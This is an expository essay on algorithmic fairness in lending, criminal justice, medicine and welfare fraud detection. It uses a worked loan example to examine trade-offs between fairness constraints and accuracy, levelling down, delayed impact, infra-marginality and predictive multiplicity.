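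Other constraints are less reliable. Demographic parity fails when repayers in B are missing from the records, because the best rule then seems to approve too few people in B to satisfy parity. Equalized odds fails when the records mislabel repayers, because approving one of them then looks like a false positive.

The theorem doesn't apply to the loan example if the base rates really are 60% and 40%. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends it to any distribution of data, but still requires the most accurate rule to be fair already, as well as robust. The constraint therefore helps by adding correct information about the groups that is missing from the biased records, but if the groups truly differ, the information it adds is wrong.

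Wick and colleagues found both effects in simulations. They took the COMPAS data, treated the recorded reoffending as the truth, and created biased labels from it. They also removed some cases so that the groups had equal base rates. Fairer models looked less accurate when tested against the biased labels, but they were more accurate than an ordinary model when tested against the original labels, and their advantage grew with the amount of bias. When the researchers kept the original difference in base rates, fairness at first reduced accuracy and helped only once the label bias was large enough. The NeurIPS conference (2019) accepted the paper for its ideas but noted that reviewers were dissatisfied with the experiments.

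A constraint can also fail when the training sample is unrepresentative. Two of the fair models that Wick and colleagues tested, including one that used reweighing, overcompensated when the sample contained too few positive cases from the protected group. *How to be fair?* (2024), however, concludes that reweighing corrects such selection bias but not label bias.

In more recent tests, the effect on accuracy varied by method. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025) tested classifiers on face images with two levels of label bias. At the higher level, ordinary training gave 77.0% accuracy and a demographic parity gap of 25.2 points. A method called FERM did slightly better on both, with 78.0% and 22.5 points. Another, FairBatch, lowered accuracy to 72.1% without narrowing the gap, which was 25.4 points.

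### Is the trade-off a myth?

Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, argues that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy. He says a real trade-off arises only when the definition of fairness doesn't incorporate accuracy and the recorded outcome is unbiased and closely tracks what the decision-maker cares about.

The requirement about definitions is mistaken, because equalized odds, equal opportunity and predictive parity can all conflict with accuracy. Cofone says they can't, since they are defined in terms of correct and incorrect predictions. But they only require errors to be equal across groups, and equal errors can still be frequent. A lender that approved people by tossing a coin would satisfy equalized odds. In the loan example, where the records are correct, equal opportunity and equalized odds each lower accuracy by 3.3 points, and predictive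 parity also lowers it.

Noise in the recorded outcomes also doesn't necessarily make the loss of accuracy less real. Suppose random clerical errors reverse one in ten of the recorded outcomes in both groups. A recorded accuracy of 70% then means a true accuracy of 75%, and 66% means 70%, so demographic parity lowers true accuracy by 5 points rather than 4. Cofone's point is stronger when the recorded outcome has little to do with the goal, such as when an employer looking for good workers predicts who resembles its current staff.

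Cofone's argument about bias is much better. The frontier argument is valid for any fixed outcome, but it doesn't establish that the outcome is the right one. Corbett-Davies and colleagues counted arrests for violent crime, and Cofone cites a meta-analysis that found police are consistently more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones. Some of the estimated 9% increase in violent crime could therefore reflect whom the police arrest. This doesn't mean the true increase is zero, and Cofone concedes that a fairness adjustment may correct too little or too much.

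Cofone's example of a real trade-off is software that looks for skin cancer in photographs. A biopsy can establish whether a patient has melanoma, and the disease is more common in people with lighter skin. If the software had to flag equal shares of light-skinned and dark-skinned patients, it would miss cancers in one group, lead to unnecessary biopsies in the other, or do both.

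## Does a constraint leave the people it is meant to help better off?

Accuracy measures how many errors a model makes, but not whom they affect. In the loan example, demographic parity gives loans to 200 people in group B with a score of 0.4, and 120 of them default. The constraint is meant to help these people, so whether they are glad they got the loan matters more than the effect on accuracy. A default can leave a borrower worse off than a refusal would have.

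### When more loans hurt the borrowers

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a one-step model of this problem. Each person has a credit rating. A repaid loan raises it by g points, a default lowers it by h points, and a refusal leaves it alone. For a borrower who repays with probability p, the expected change is

Δ(p) = p × g − (1 − p) × h

Adding this up over everyone the lender approves and dividing by the size of the group gives the group's average change. Liu and colleagues call this change improvement if it is positive, stagnation if it is zero and active harm if it is negative. They call it relative harm when a group does worse than it would have under an unconstrained lender, even if its ratings go up.

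Suppose a repaid loan adds 50 points to a borrower's rating. The table gives the average change in B for three sizes of penalty when the lender makes 1,000 loans in total.

| Points lost in a default | One cutoff of 0.5 | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | +7.5 | +8.3 | +8.5 |
| 50 | +5.0 | +3.3 | +3.0 |
| 100 | 0 | −6.7 | −8.0 |

The same decisions help B in the top row, cause relative harm in the middle row and cause active harm in the bottom row. The definitions of fairness don't distinguish the three cases, because no definition takes into account what happens after the decision.

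As the approval rate increases, the average change rises while the lender is adding people who will probably repay, then falls once the lender reaches people who probably won't. With a 50-point penalty, B's average change peaks at an approval rate of 30% and becomes negative above about 67%. A constraint changes the group's approval rate, and the result depends on the starting rate and how far it moves.

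Liu and colleagues assume that lenders are more cautious than borrowers need to be. A bank loses the money it lent if the borrower defaults but earns only interest if the borrower repays, so any loan that is profitable on average should also raise the borrower's rating on average. Under this assumption, an unconstrained lender never causes active harm. There may also be people whom the bank refuses but who would gain from a loan, and a constraint helps if it reaches them and then stops. (The bottom row of the table breaks the assumption. The lender approves people with a score of 0.6, who lose 10 points on average.)

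Demographic parity is especially likely to harm small groups. Suppose only 100 people in B apply, with the usual mix of scores, alongside 1,000 in A. Changing decisions about B now adds few errors, so the lender can reach demographic parity with the fewest errors by leaving decisions about A unchanged and approving 70% of B. The 40 extra loans go to 30 people with a score of 0.4 and 10 people with a score of 0.2. With a 50-point penalty, the average change in B falls from +5 to −1. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if approving the disadvantaged group at the other group's unconstrained rate would lower its ratings, then demographic parity causes active harm whenever that group is a small enough share of the population.

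Equal opportunity can overshoot in the same way, and neither definition is always safer. When the two groups' score distributions have the same shape and differ only by a shift, equal opportunity avoids active harm in some cases where demographic parity causes it. But equal opportunity can reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. This happens if an unconstrained lender approves a smaller share of that group than of the other group, but a larger share of those who would repay, which is possible when scores vary widely within the disadvantaged group.

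Liu and colleagues simulated lending to Black and white borrowers using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Repaying a loan added 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting took away 150, so borrowers gained on average only if their chance of repaying was above two thirds. When a default lost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score, while equal opportunity had about the same effect as no constraint. When a default lost the bank ten times as much, neither constraint lowered the average. This is probably because an unconstrained bank lends above a repayment chance of 0.8 in the first case, but only above 0.91 in the second. At the higher cutoff, the bank turns away more people who would have gained from a loan, so a constraint can help more of them.

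Constraints are also more likely to help if the lender underestimates the disadvantaged group's chances of repaying, because without a constraint it would refuse too many applicants from that group. This is another way label bias changes the case for a constraint.

These results cover a single round of lending and assume that a refusal does the applicant no harm. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) includes a simulation that uses the same score changes but also takes 50 points from everyone the lender refuses. The expected score change from a loan is 225p − 150, where p is the probability of repayment, so a borrower does better with a loan than without one whenever p is above 0.44, instead of 0.67. Many loans that look harmful in the original model therefore do less harm than a refusal would.

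Valdrighi and colleagues asked whether a fairer lending rule could also benefit the lender once borrowers' scores have changed and they apply again. They found that this depends on the kind of fairness. A constraint that aims to improve the worse-off group's position never lowers anyone's approval rate. The lender gives up a little money on borrowers just below its cutoff, but some of them repay and come back as better risks. In simulations with credit scores, giving fairness too small a weight was worse for both sides than some larger weight. At the smallest weight that avoided this, the cutoff for Black applicants dropped from about 655 to between 620 and 550, depending on how much a repaid loan raised a score. The cutoff for white applicants didn't change.

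If the aim is instead to close the gap between the groups, the constraint also raises the cutoff for white applicants. They were 88% of the simulated population, and the lender's losses on them outweighed its gains on Black applicants, so the lender did best with no constraint. However, in an earlier model of lending over a longer period, from *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019), demographic parity harms the advantaged group for a while but eventually leaves both groups better off.

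Better results for a lender are poor evidence that borrowers are better off. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which a default lowered a borrower's score and nothing could raise it. As the weight on fairness grew, the lender approved more Black applicants who were likely to default, and the group's average chance of repaying fell. Yet the lender's accuracy improved, because it was now correct to refuse people whose earlier defaults had made them unlikely to repay.

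A lender that wants to help a group could aim for that directly. Liu and colleagues suggest maximizing the group's average change subject to a limit on lost profit, and *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes how to train a classifier under limits on its delayed impact. Both approaches need a good estimate of how a decision affects people. Lenders and regulators may not have one, but without it they also can't know whether demographic parity will help the group.

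### Levelling down

The lender can reach demographic parity without approving any more applicants. If it cuts approvals in A from 700 to 300, both groups have an approval rate of 30%. In A, 400 people lose loans, including 260 who would have repaid, and nobody in B gains anything. Reaching equality by making one group worse off without making another better off is called levelling down.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that the usual way of enforcing fairness encourages developers to close gaps between groups by making the better-off group worse off. They imagine software that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developer can reduce the gap by moving some Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk", starting with those about whom the software is least certain. This catches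 more cancers but leads to some unnecessary scans. At some point, moving more Black patients would produce too many false alarms, but a gap remains. The developer can still close it by moving white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". This equalizes the rates by making the software miss more cancers in white patients, without improving any Black patient's health.

A parity requirement restricts only the difference between two groups' approval rates, so approving everybody or nobody satisfies it. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that complies. Changing decisions near the cutoff reduces accuracy least, and both groups have people there, so the most accurate model generally approves fewer people in one group and more in the other, even if developers don't intend this. In the loan example, any common approval rate between 40% and 60% produces 680 wrong decisions, compared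 with 720 at 30% or 70%.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. One applied the reductions method to census data, and another applied reweighing to German credit data. Each time, the targeted rate rose in the disadvantaged group and fell in the advantaged group. They concede that this doesn't settle whether the losses were necessary. They cite better evidence from Zietlow and colleagues' work on computer vision, where most of the fairness methods tested reduced the average true positive rate of every group.

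Standard reports hide such losses because they give one number, the gap, instead of a rate for each group.

Philosophers use the "levelling down objection" against strict egalitarians, who value only equality. On that view, if some people had public housing and others didn't, abolishing it would be an improvement. Hardly anyone holds this strict view, since most egalitarians also care how well off people are. Mittelstadt and colleagues think that machine learning researchers have adopted it by accident, by measuring only the gaps between groups. They propose setting a minimum rate for each group instead. For example, a hospital could require software to find at least a certain share of the cancers in every group, which wouldn't require it to find fewer in a group already above the minimum.

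I find no good reply to this argument for cancer screening, where one patient's correct diagnosis rarely prevents another's.

The levelling-down objection is weaker where the benefit is scarce. If the lender has money for only 1,000 loans, each new loan in B has to come from somebody in A, so the benefit is redistributed rather than wasted. Raising everybody to the higher approval rate can also do harm. If the lender has unlimited money and approves 700 people in B, as it does in A, 260 of the 400 new borrowers default. With a 50-point penalty for each default, B's average change falls from +5 to −1, which leaves the group worse off on average.

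### Does it matter whether the model can see the group?

*Fairness May Backfire* (Yang, Chang and Chen, 2026) analyses the most accurate rule that satisfies a given constraint, so its results don't depend on a particular algorithm or a small sample. It covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal false positive rates. If the rule is allowed to use group membership, the rate that the constraint targets never falls in the disadvantaged group and never rises in the advantaged group. Tightening the constraint pushes both rates further in the same directions.

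In the loan example, demographic parity lowers the repayment rate among approved applicants from 66.7% to 56% in group B and raises it from 71.4% to 76% in group A. Yang and colleagues worry that the extra defaults in B hurt the borrowers and make their group look riskier to anyone who later studies the records.

A guarantee that B never loses approvals doesn't ensure that it gains any. Suppose the lender considers a bad loan 20% worse than wrongly refusing a good borrower, and a regulator tells it to halve the 40-point gap. Refusing someone with a score of 0.6 has a net cost of 0.6 − 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.12, while approving someone with a score of 0.4 has one of 1.2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.32. The lender therefore halves the gap by refusing 200 people in A whom it would otherwise have approved, and the number of approvals in B stays the same.

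If the rule can't use group membership, even the weaker guarantee disappears. In the city from earlier, 80% of B live in the north and 80% of A live in the south. Under such a rule, the same lender can halve the gap by refusing everyone in the south with a score of 0.6. This removes 240 approvals in A and 40 in B, leaving 460 in A and 260 in B. The regulator sees the gap fall from 40 points to 20, but B has lost 40 loans and gained none. Yang and colleagues call people like these 40 "masked" candidates, because their features look more typical of the other group.

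For demographic parity, the best blinded rule approves a person with features x if

η(x) > c + λ × ν(x)

where η(x) is the chance of repaying, c is the original cutoff, and ν(x) is positive for features more typical of A and negative for features more typical of B. As λ rises from zero, the decision about x changes when λ reaches (η(x) − c)/ν(x). If this ratio is no higher for any A-like features than for any B-like features, the constraint works entirely by refusing people, and neither group's approval rate can rise. If the order is reversed, it works entirely by approving people, and neither rate can fall. These conditions are strict, and real data will often satisfy neither. A developer then has to check each group's rates before and after.

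Even with group membership available, some definitions harm the group that people usually want to protect. In the loan example, group B received 68 fewer loans under predictive parity, and in court the same constraint can put more Black defendants in jail. In ProPublica's COMPAS data, the higher-risk label was right slightly more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Suppose a court detained everyone with that label and then had to make it equally reliable for both groups without changing the total number of detainees. It would have to lower the cutoff for Black defendants, detaining some who posed less risk, and raise it for white defendants. This would increase the false positive rate for Black defendants, which was already higher than the rate for white defendants. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025), a dissertation that derives the best decision rules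 under various constraints, also identifies cases where a supposedly fair constraint leaves some subgroups significantly worse off.

### Causal constraints and policies that nobody prefers

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) prove in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that these problems usually also affect causal definitions of fairness, which are based on what a decision does to people or how group membership influenced it. In their example, a college has a limited number of places, and everyone with a say in admissions wants more graduates. They differ in how much they value admitting more students from an underrepresented group. Some may not value it at all, but nobody is against it.

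The theorem covers counterfactual fairness and a looser version that blocks the influence of group membership only along chosen causal paths. It also covers a causal form of equalized odds, which requires the chance of admission to be the same in each group among students who would graduate if admitted, and likewise among students who wouldn't. For almost every possible population, any policy that satisfies one of these definitions is "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that the college could adopt another policy, without adding places, that every one of these people would prefer.

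The proof starts from the fact that every policy without such an alternative uses a cutoff for each group. Equalized odds requires the groups to have equal admission rates among students who would graduate, and also among those who wouldn't. The first requirement ties one group's cutoff to the other's, and the number of places then fixes both. With both cutoffs fixed, the second requirement can be met only by coincidence. This coincidence occurs in the loan example because its two groups have mirror-image scores.

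Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 college applicants. For every causal definition of fairness they tried, some other policy produced both more graduates and a more diverse class than the policy that met the definition. Under counterfactual fairness, the college's best policy was to admit everyone with the same probability, regardless of test scores.

Counterfactual fairness can force a college to give every applicant the same chance of admission, whatever their test scores. It requires the applicants with the highest chance to have the same chance, on average, as the people they might have been in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if everything in it does, so all those counterfactual people must have the highest chance too. If an applicant with any test score might have had any other score in the other group, then everyone must have that same chance. If the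 college also considered a feature that race doesn't affect, such as age, it could select on age but still not on test scores.

The college could avoid the lottery if belonging to a group changed everyone's test score by the same number of points. It could then use cutoffs that differed by that number. The earlier illustration of counterfactual fairness, in which an applicant's income would have been exactly $10,000 higher in group A, assumed a uniform effect of this kind. Nilforoshan and colleagues think that the real effects of race vary much more from person to person, which seems right.

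The broader theorem excludes populations in which many people have exactly the same value to the college, so it doesn't apply directly to the loan table, which has four scores. One causal definition is a partial exception to the theorem. It requires that rejected applicants in each group would have been equally likely to graduate if admitted, and a policy that satisfies it can sometimes be efficient, though not in the simulated college.

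The theorem's most important assumption is about what people want, and it excludes anyone who thinks it wrong for race to influence an admission, whatever the consequences. The theorem therefore doesn't refute that view, but it does undermine the argument that a causal constraint will help disadvantaged students.

### Removing race from medical formulas

Doctors have recently been taking race out of formulas that used it for decades, which provides a real test of blinding. A lung function test compares how much air a patient can blow out with the amount expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. The older equations also used race and predicted lower values for Black patients, so the same reading looked healthier in a Black patient than in a white one.

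Diao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations*, estimated what would happen if the United States switched to race-neutral equations. The switch would change whether about 12.5 million people are classified as having impaired breathing and whether 2.28 million qualify for certain jobs. Diagnoses of breathing impairment without obstructed airways would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among white people. Annual disability payments would rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for white veterans.

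These are projections, and they include both benefits and harms for Black patients. A diagnosis can bring treatment and compensation, but it can also disqualify someone from a physically demanding job. The choice of equations affects large sums of money and many careers, but it barely changes predictive accuracy. On outcomes such as symptoms, new disease and death, the two sets of equations differed by at most about 0.01 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

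In a study of colorectal cancer, a model that left out race and ethnicity did worse for Hispanic patients than one that included them. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence…*, used the records of 4,230 patients to predict whose cancer would return after surgery. Without race and ethnicity, the model missed 12.0% of recurrences among Hispanic patients and 3.1% among non-Hispanic white patients. When race and ethnicity were included, it missed 9.2% and 7.9%, respectively.

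Adding race nearly closed the gap, but more than half of the change came from the model missing more recurrences in white patients. Reporting only the gap would have hidden this. The samples were also small and the margins of error wide, so the study is better evidence that blinding a model to race can hurt a minority than of how much it hurts.

Including race in a model can help, partly because other features may predict an outcome better in one group than in another. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) found that a recorded family history of colorectal cancer predicted the disease less well for Black people than for white people, probably because the records were worse. A model that included race could account for this difference, and it placed more Black people in the high-risk group that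 might get priority for screening.

The lung and cancer results are compatible because the lung equations and cancer models used race differently. Race helped set the standard for what counted as healthy in the lung equations, so it could make a real impairment look normal. The cancer models used it to help predict an event that doctors could later check. Leaving race out is easier to defend for the lung equations than for the cancer models.

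### Amsterdam's fair fraud detector

Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to build a fair model. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Lighthouse Reports and MIT Technology Review, 2025) describes the model, Smart Check, which scored welfare applications and flagged those that investigators should examine for errors or fraud. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and treat them more equally than its caseworkers did.

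Smart Check used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and past benefits. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model that shows how much each feature contributes to a score. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Even without nationality as a feature, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones in tests. The developers reweighted the training data, and the gap in those tests largely closed.

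In 2023, the city ran a pilot for about three months on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Smart Check now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did but was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city had promised a fairer and more effective system, and it ended the project that November.

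A few months of data aren't enough to establish exactly why the bias reversed. But reweighing balances the groups only in the training records, which came from people the city had already chosen to investigate. The pilot scored everyone who applied, so a correction fitted to the old cases might not have suited the new ones.

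## How does a model's uncertainty become disparity between groups?

The gaps that developers try to close with fairness constraints come partly from uncertainty. In the loan example, the groups' repayment rates differ by 20 percentage points, but their approval rates differ by 40. The extra 20 points arise when the lender turns chances into decisions. Of the 300 people in A with a score of 0.6, 180 would repay. The lender can't tell which 180, so it approves all 300. It also refuses everyone with a score of 0.4, although 40% of them would repay. In effect, the cutoff rounds each chance up to a yes or down to a no. Most people in A are above the cutoff and most people in B are below it, so A gets 100 more loans than it has repayers and B gets 100 fewer.

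| What the lender knows | Approved in A | Approved in B | Repayers refused in A | Repayers refused in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who will repay | 600 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| The four scores | 700 | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| Only each person's group | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 400 |

The bottom row is the case from earlier in which everyone's score is their group's repayment rate.

The gap widens when the lender loses information about individuals but still knows their group. Less information doesn't always widen it. The deliberately coarse scores described earlier, which equalized error rates without showing the lender anyone's group, led to 400 approvals in A and about 333 in B. A lender that knew nothing about applicants, not even their group, would have to treat everyone alike.

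Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, work out how much unfairness a given amount of uncertainty produces. They consider two kinds. Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome, and miscalibration is the difference between their repayment rates among people with the same score. If the scores are calibrated for the population as a whole, then

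imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (A's share of repayers − A's share of defaulters)

where both terms on the left are weighted sums that count people most where the groups overlap. In the loan example, the mean squared error is 0.20, and A makes up 60% of repayers and 40% of defaulters, so the total is 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04. It is all imbalance, because the scores are calibrated in each group. With perfect information the total is 0, and with only group membership it is 0.048. If the lender gives everybody a score of 0.5, the total is 0.05. The imbalance disappears, but miscalibration more than replaces it.

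A developer who leaves the mean squared error unchanged can therefore only exchange one kind of unfairness for the other. In Elzayn and Goldin's tests on the COMPAS data, methods that reduced one kind tended to increase the other, and they raised the total because they made the scores less accurate. Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements. This holds for the sum of these two measures but not for demographic parity, since a lender with perfect information still has a 20-point gap in approvals. The sum can also hide unfairness, because unfairness against group A cancels unfairness against group B.

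### Why error rates differ under a single cutoff

An error rate averages over everyone on one side of a cutoff, including people far from it. It therefore usually differs between groups with different score distributions, even if the lender treats every score the same way. Economists and statisticians call this infra-marginality, and it first caused problems in tests for discrimination by people.

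The outcome test, for example, compares how often decisions succeed in each group. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the lender has probably been holding them to a higher standard. In the loan example, the lender uses one cutoff, and the least promising people it approves have a 60% chance of repaying in both groups. The test still indicates bias against A, because 71.4% of approved applicants repay in A and 66.7% in B. A's average is higher only because more of its approved applicants have a score of 0.8.

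The test can also miss discrimination. Suppose the lender also approves 100 of the 200 people in A with a score of 0.4, but nobody in B with that score. The repayment rate among approved applicants in A falls to 67.5%, almost the same as B's, so the lender looks fair.

In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) designed a test that estimates each group's cutoff and risk distribution together. They applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the ordinary outcome test can give misleading results on real data.

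*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) extends the point to algorithms and concludes that differences in error rates reveal more about the shapes of the risk distributions than about the quality of the decisions. This is a good reason not to infer discrimination from unequal error rates alone, but whether to pursue equal error rates anyway is a separate moral question. It is also hard to confirm that risk distributions explain a disparity in a particular case, because the explanation depends on people's true chances of the outcome, which may be unknown, as *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) acknowledges.

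### When one group has thinner records

The shape of a group's risk distribution depends partly on what the lender has recorded about its members. Suppose half the people at each score in B have hardly any credit history, so the lender knows only their group. It gives these 500 people B's average score of 0.4 and refuses them all. Approvals in B fall from 300 to 150, and only 100 of B's 400 repayers get a loan, even though nobody in B has become less likely to repay and every score is still calibrated.

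Thin records would have the opposite effect in A. The lender would give 500 people A's average score of 0.6 and approve them all, which would raise A's approvals from 700 to 850. Missing information moves people's scores towards their group's average, so it hurts a group whose average is below the cutoff and helps a group whose average is above it.

Something similar happens in American mortgage lending. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) combined credit reports on 50 million people with property and demographic records. They found that VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants than for others. They included people whose mortgage applications had failed by checking whether they defaulted on other debts, such as car loans.

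They then tried training a separate model for each group and giving disadvantaged groups more weight in training, but these changes barely narrowed the difference. Differences in the content of people's credit files explained about half the gap in predictive power. The files differed in how many loans people had held, for how long, of what types, and with what record of default.

Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise scores would cut disparities in approval rates by about half. Nearly half of the added approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom lenders had wrongly refused by their own criteria. These estimates are less certain than the finding about thin files because they come from a simplified model of lenders' decisions that assumes risk and noise both follow bell curves. The problem can also perpetuate itself, because someone who can't get a loan can't build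 a credit history.

### How much of the disparity could a better model remove?

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separates the disparity that the data make unavoidable from the disparity that the developer's choices add. The dividing line is a frontier, the best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness that a developer could reach by knowing the data distribution exactly. Aleatoric discrimination is the limit set by this frontier, and epistemic discrimination is the distance between an actual model and the frontier.

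In the loan example, the lottery that approved each applicant with a probability equal to their score was 60% accurate and had a 20-point gap in approvals. The best rule that uses the same scores and has the same gap is 68% accurate. The 8-point difference in accuracy is epistemic, since the lender could recover it by choosing a better rule.

For real data, the frontier is hard to find because there are far too many possible rules to check. Wang and colleagues describe each rule only by its true and false positive rates in each group, which is enough to calculate accuracy and most fairness measures. Some combinations of these rates can't be achieved with the available features. To exclude them, they use a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the 1950s about when one source of information is more useful than another. Their algorithm starts with a set that contains every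 achievable combination and some unachievable ones, finds the best combination, and checks whether it is achievable. If it isn't, the algorithm adds a condition that excludes it and tries again. This gives an upper bound on the frontier. Existing fairness methods give a lower bound, because real models have achieved their results.

On standard datasets, including COMPAS and American census data, the two bounds almost met. The reductions method was among those that came close to the frontier, so new methods could gain little on these datasets. However, Wang and colleagues trained and tested the models on the same records to remove errors from limited data. The results therefore show how well the methods work when data are plentiful, and a lender with few records could be much further from the frontier.

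They then deleted 10% of the entries for one group and 10%, 50% or 70% for the other, and filled each blank with that feature's most common value. As the difference in missing entries grew, both the frontier and the accuracy of the reductions method fell. Wang and colleagues call this loss aleatoric because no model can undo it using the dataset as it stands, but a lender could still collect the missing entries.

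### Fairness as a range of values

A lender measures the gap between groups in one sample of people, and the gap will be different in the next sample. Suppose the lender's rule approves exactly half of each group in the long run. With 1,000 new applicants from each group every year, chance alone makes the approval rates differ by more than 5 percentage points in about 2% of years. With 100 from each group, this happens in about 44% of years.

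The lender in this example at least knows its long-run rates. Usually the rule itself is also uncertain, because the developer could have had different training data or made different choices. Panero and colleagues divide the total uncertainty in a prediction into four parts:

total = aleatoric + model estimation + model selection + data

The aleatoric part would remain even if the developer knew the right kind of model and all its settings. Model estimation is the uncertainty about the settings of a chosen kind of model, and model selection is the uncertainty about which kind to choose. The last part exists because the developer could have had a different sample of people. If variance is the measure of uncertainty, the formula follows from applying the law of total variance at each level. The measure of unfairness, which a regulator would want to know about, can be divided the same way.

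To see how much unfairness varies, they use a nested bootstrap:

1. Draw a new dataset at random from the original records, allowing the same record to appear more than once.
2. Split it into a training set and a validation set.
3. Draw many new samples from the training set in the same way, and fit a model to each one with the chosen limit on unfairness.
4. Measure each model's unfairness and accuracy on the validation set.
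5. Repeat from the first step, and look at the whole spread of results.

Panero and colleagues applied this to the grades of 20,800 American law students and to 5,855 defendants in the COMPAS data. For grades, they measured unfairness as the share of the variation in predictions that came from race, sex and age, and they used a similar measure for reoffending. In both cases, the models' unfairness was centred close to the limit, but some models exceeded it, and the spread was wider for COMPAS. Limits of 0.2 and 0.5 gave statistically indistinguishable COMPAS models, so a court that insisted on the stricter limit might get much the same model.

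They conclude that a model's compliance is probabilistic, and that a developer who wants to be reasonably sure of meeting a limit has to aim below it. How far below depends on the data. This seems clearly right, and the true uncertainty is probably larger than they found, because their experiments measured the variation from estimation and sampling but not from the choice of model.

### Is disparity inevitable?

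In *No-Free-Fairness*, Than (2026) argues that disparity is built into learning itself and offers three theorems. All three measure fairness by a ratio ε, a rule's average loss for people outside some group divided by its average loss for people inside it. Parity means ε = 1.

The first theorem concerns tasks with unavoidable errors. Let m be the group's average cost under the best possible rule, and let p be the group's share of the population. Then the overall cost of any rule is at least

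ε × m if ε is at most 1, and ε × m × (1 − p) if ε is above 1

Than takes this to mean that "any decision rule is either bad or unfair". The loan example is a counterexample, at least for groups A and B. If the theorem's cost is the share of wrong decisions, the best rule is wrong 30% of the time in both groups, so ε is 1. The theorem then requires an overall error rate of at least 30%, which is the best rule's rate, so the lender achieves parity without making more wrong decisions.

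The bound does force a trade-off when one group is harder to predict. If half of B has thin credit records, the lowest possible error rate is 35% in B and 30% in A. The lender can equalize the two only by making more mistakes in A, which raises the overall error rate from 32.5% to 35%. This is called levelling down, and Than's theorem correctly implies that the lender has no better way to equalize the rates. The theorem also applies to any other division of the population, such as applicants close to the cutoff and applicants far from it. Error rates will nearly always differ across some such division, but few people would want a lender to make more mistakes on easy cases just to match the hard ones.

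The first theorem gives no bound for demographic parity or equalized odds, because it applies only when even the best rule has a positive cost. Than also says that the framework covers demographic parity, with each approval counted as a cost of 1, but a lender can reduce this cost to zero by approving nobody. Approving nobody also reduces false positive rates to zero, and approving everybody reduces false negative rates to zero.

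The second theorem covers tasks where a perfect rule exists but the learner has only n training records. It shows that, for any learning method, the expected ratio is at least 1/4 on some task. To avoid dividing by very small numbers, the theorem replaces the group's cost with a floor c whenever the cost is lower. This bound doesn't rule out parity, because a method that achieved perfect parity every time would have a ratio of 1, which is above 1/4. Than reads the theorem as proof that no method can guarantee fairness, but that would require a bound that keeps the ratio away from 1.

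The proof has the same gap, because it puts no upper limit on the learner's mistakes inside the group and so can't establish that the learner does better there than outside. It divides everyone outside the group into at least 2n small regions and assigns each region an outcome by coin toss. The learner sees at most half of the regions and has to guess the rest, so it is wrong about at least a quarter of the people outside the group on average. A sensible learner probably would do better inside the group, where every outcome is the same, but that would show a disparity only on this one artificial task.

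Than further claims that strict fairness can require exponentially more data. Than derives this by combining a corollary, that the worst-case overall loss is at least c(1 − p)/4, with a floor c that shrinks very slowly as the data grow. But a learning method's loss doesn't depend on the floor used to report its fairness. The corollary holds for every floor up to 1, and with a floor of 1 it implies that no amount of data guarantees a low loss on every possible task, with or without a fairness requirement. This is the familiar result that learning is impossible without assumptions about the task.

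The third theorem repeats the first for a limited class of models, where m is the lowest loss that any model in the class can achieve for the group. In practice, this means that a model too simple to describe one group will perform badly for that group however much data the developer collects.

### When equally good models disagree about a person

A model's uncertainty can also make a decision about an individual depend on chance in training. Suppose the lender estimates an applicant's chance of repaying from five similar past borrowers, and the true chance is 0.6. There is a 32% chance that two or fewer of the five repaid, and the lender would then refuse the loan. With ten thousand similar borrowers, such a low estimate would almost never occur. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when equally accurate models give the same person different outputs.

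Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 100 models on different random samples of the COMPAS data. All 100 agreed that one defendant would reoffend, but they split evenly over another. To measure this, Cooper and colleagues define self-consistency as the probability that two models trained on different samples agree about a person. If B₁ of B models predict reoffending and B₀ don't, the estimate is

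1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)]

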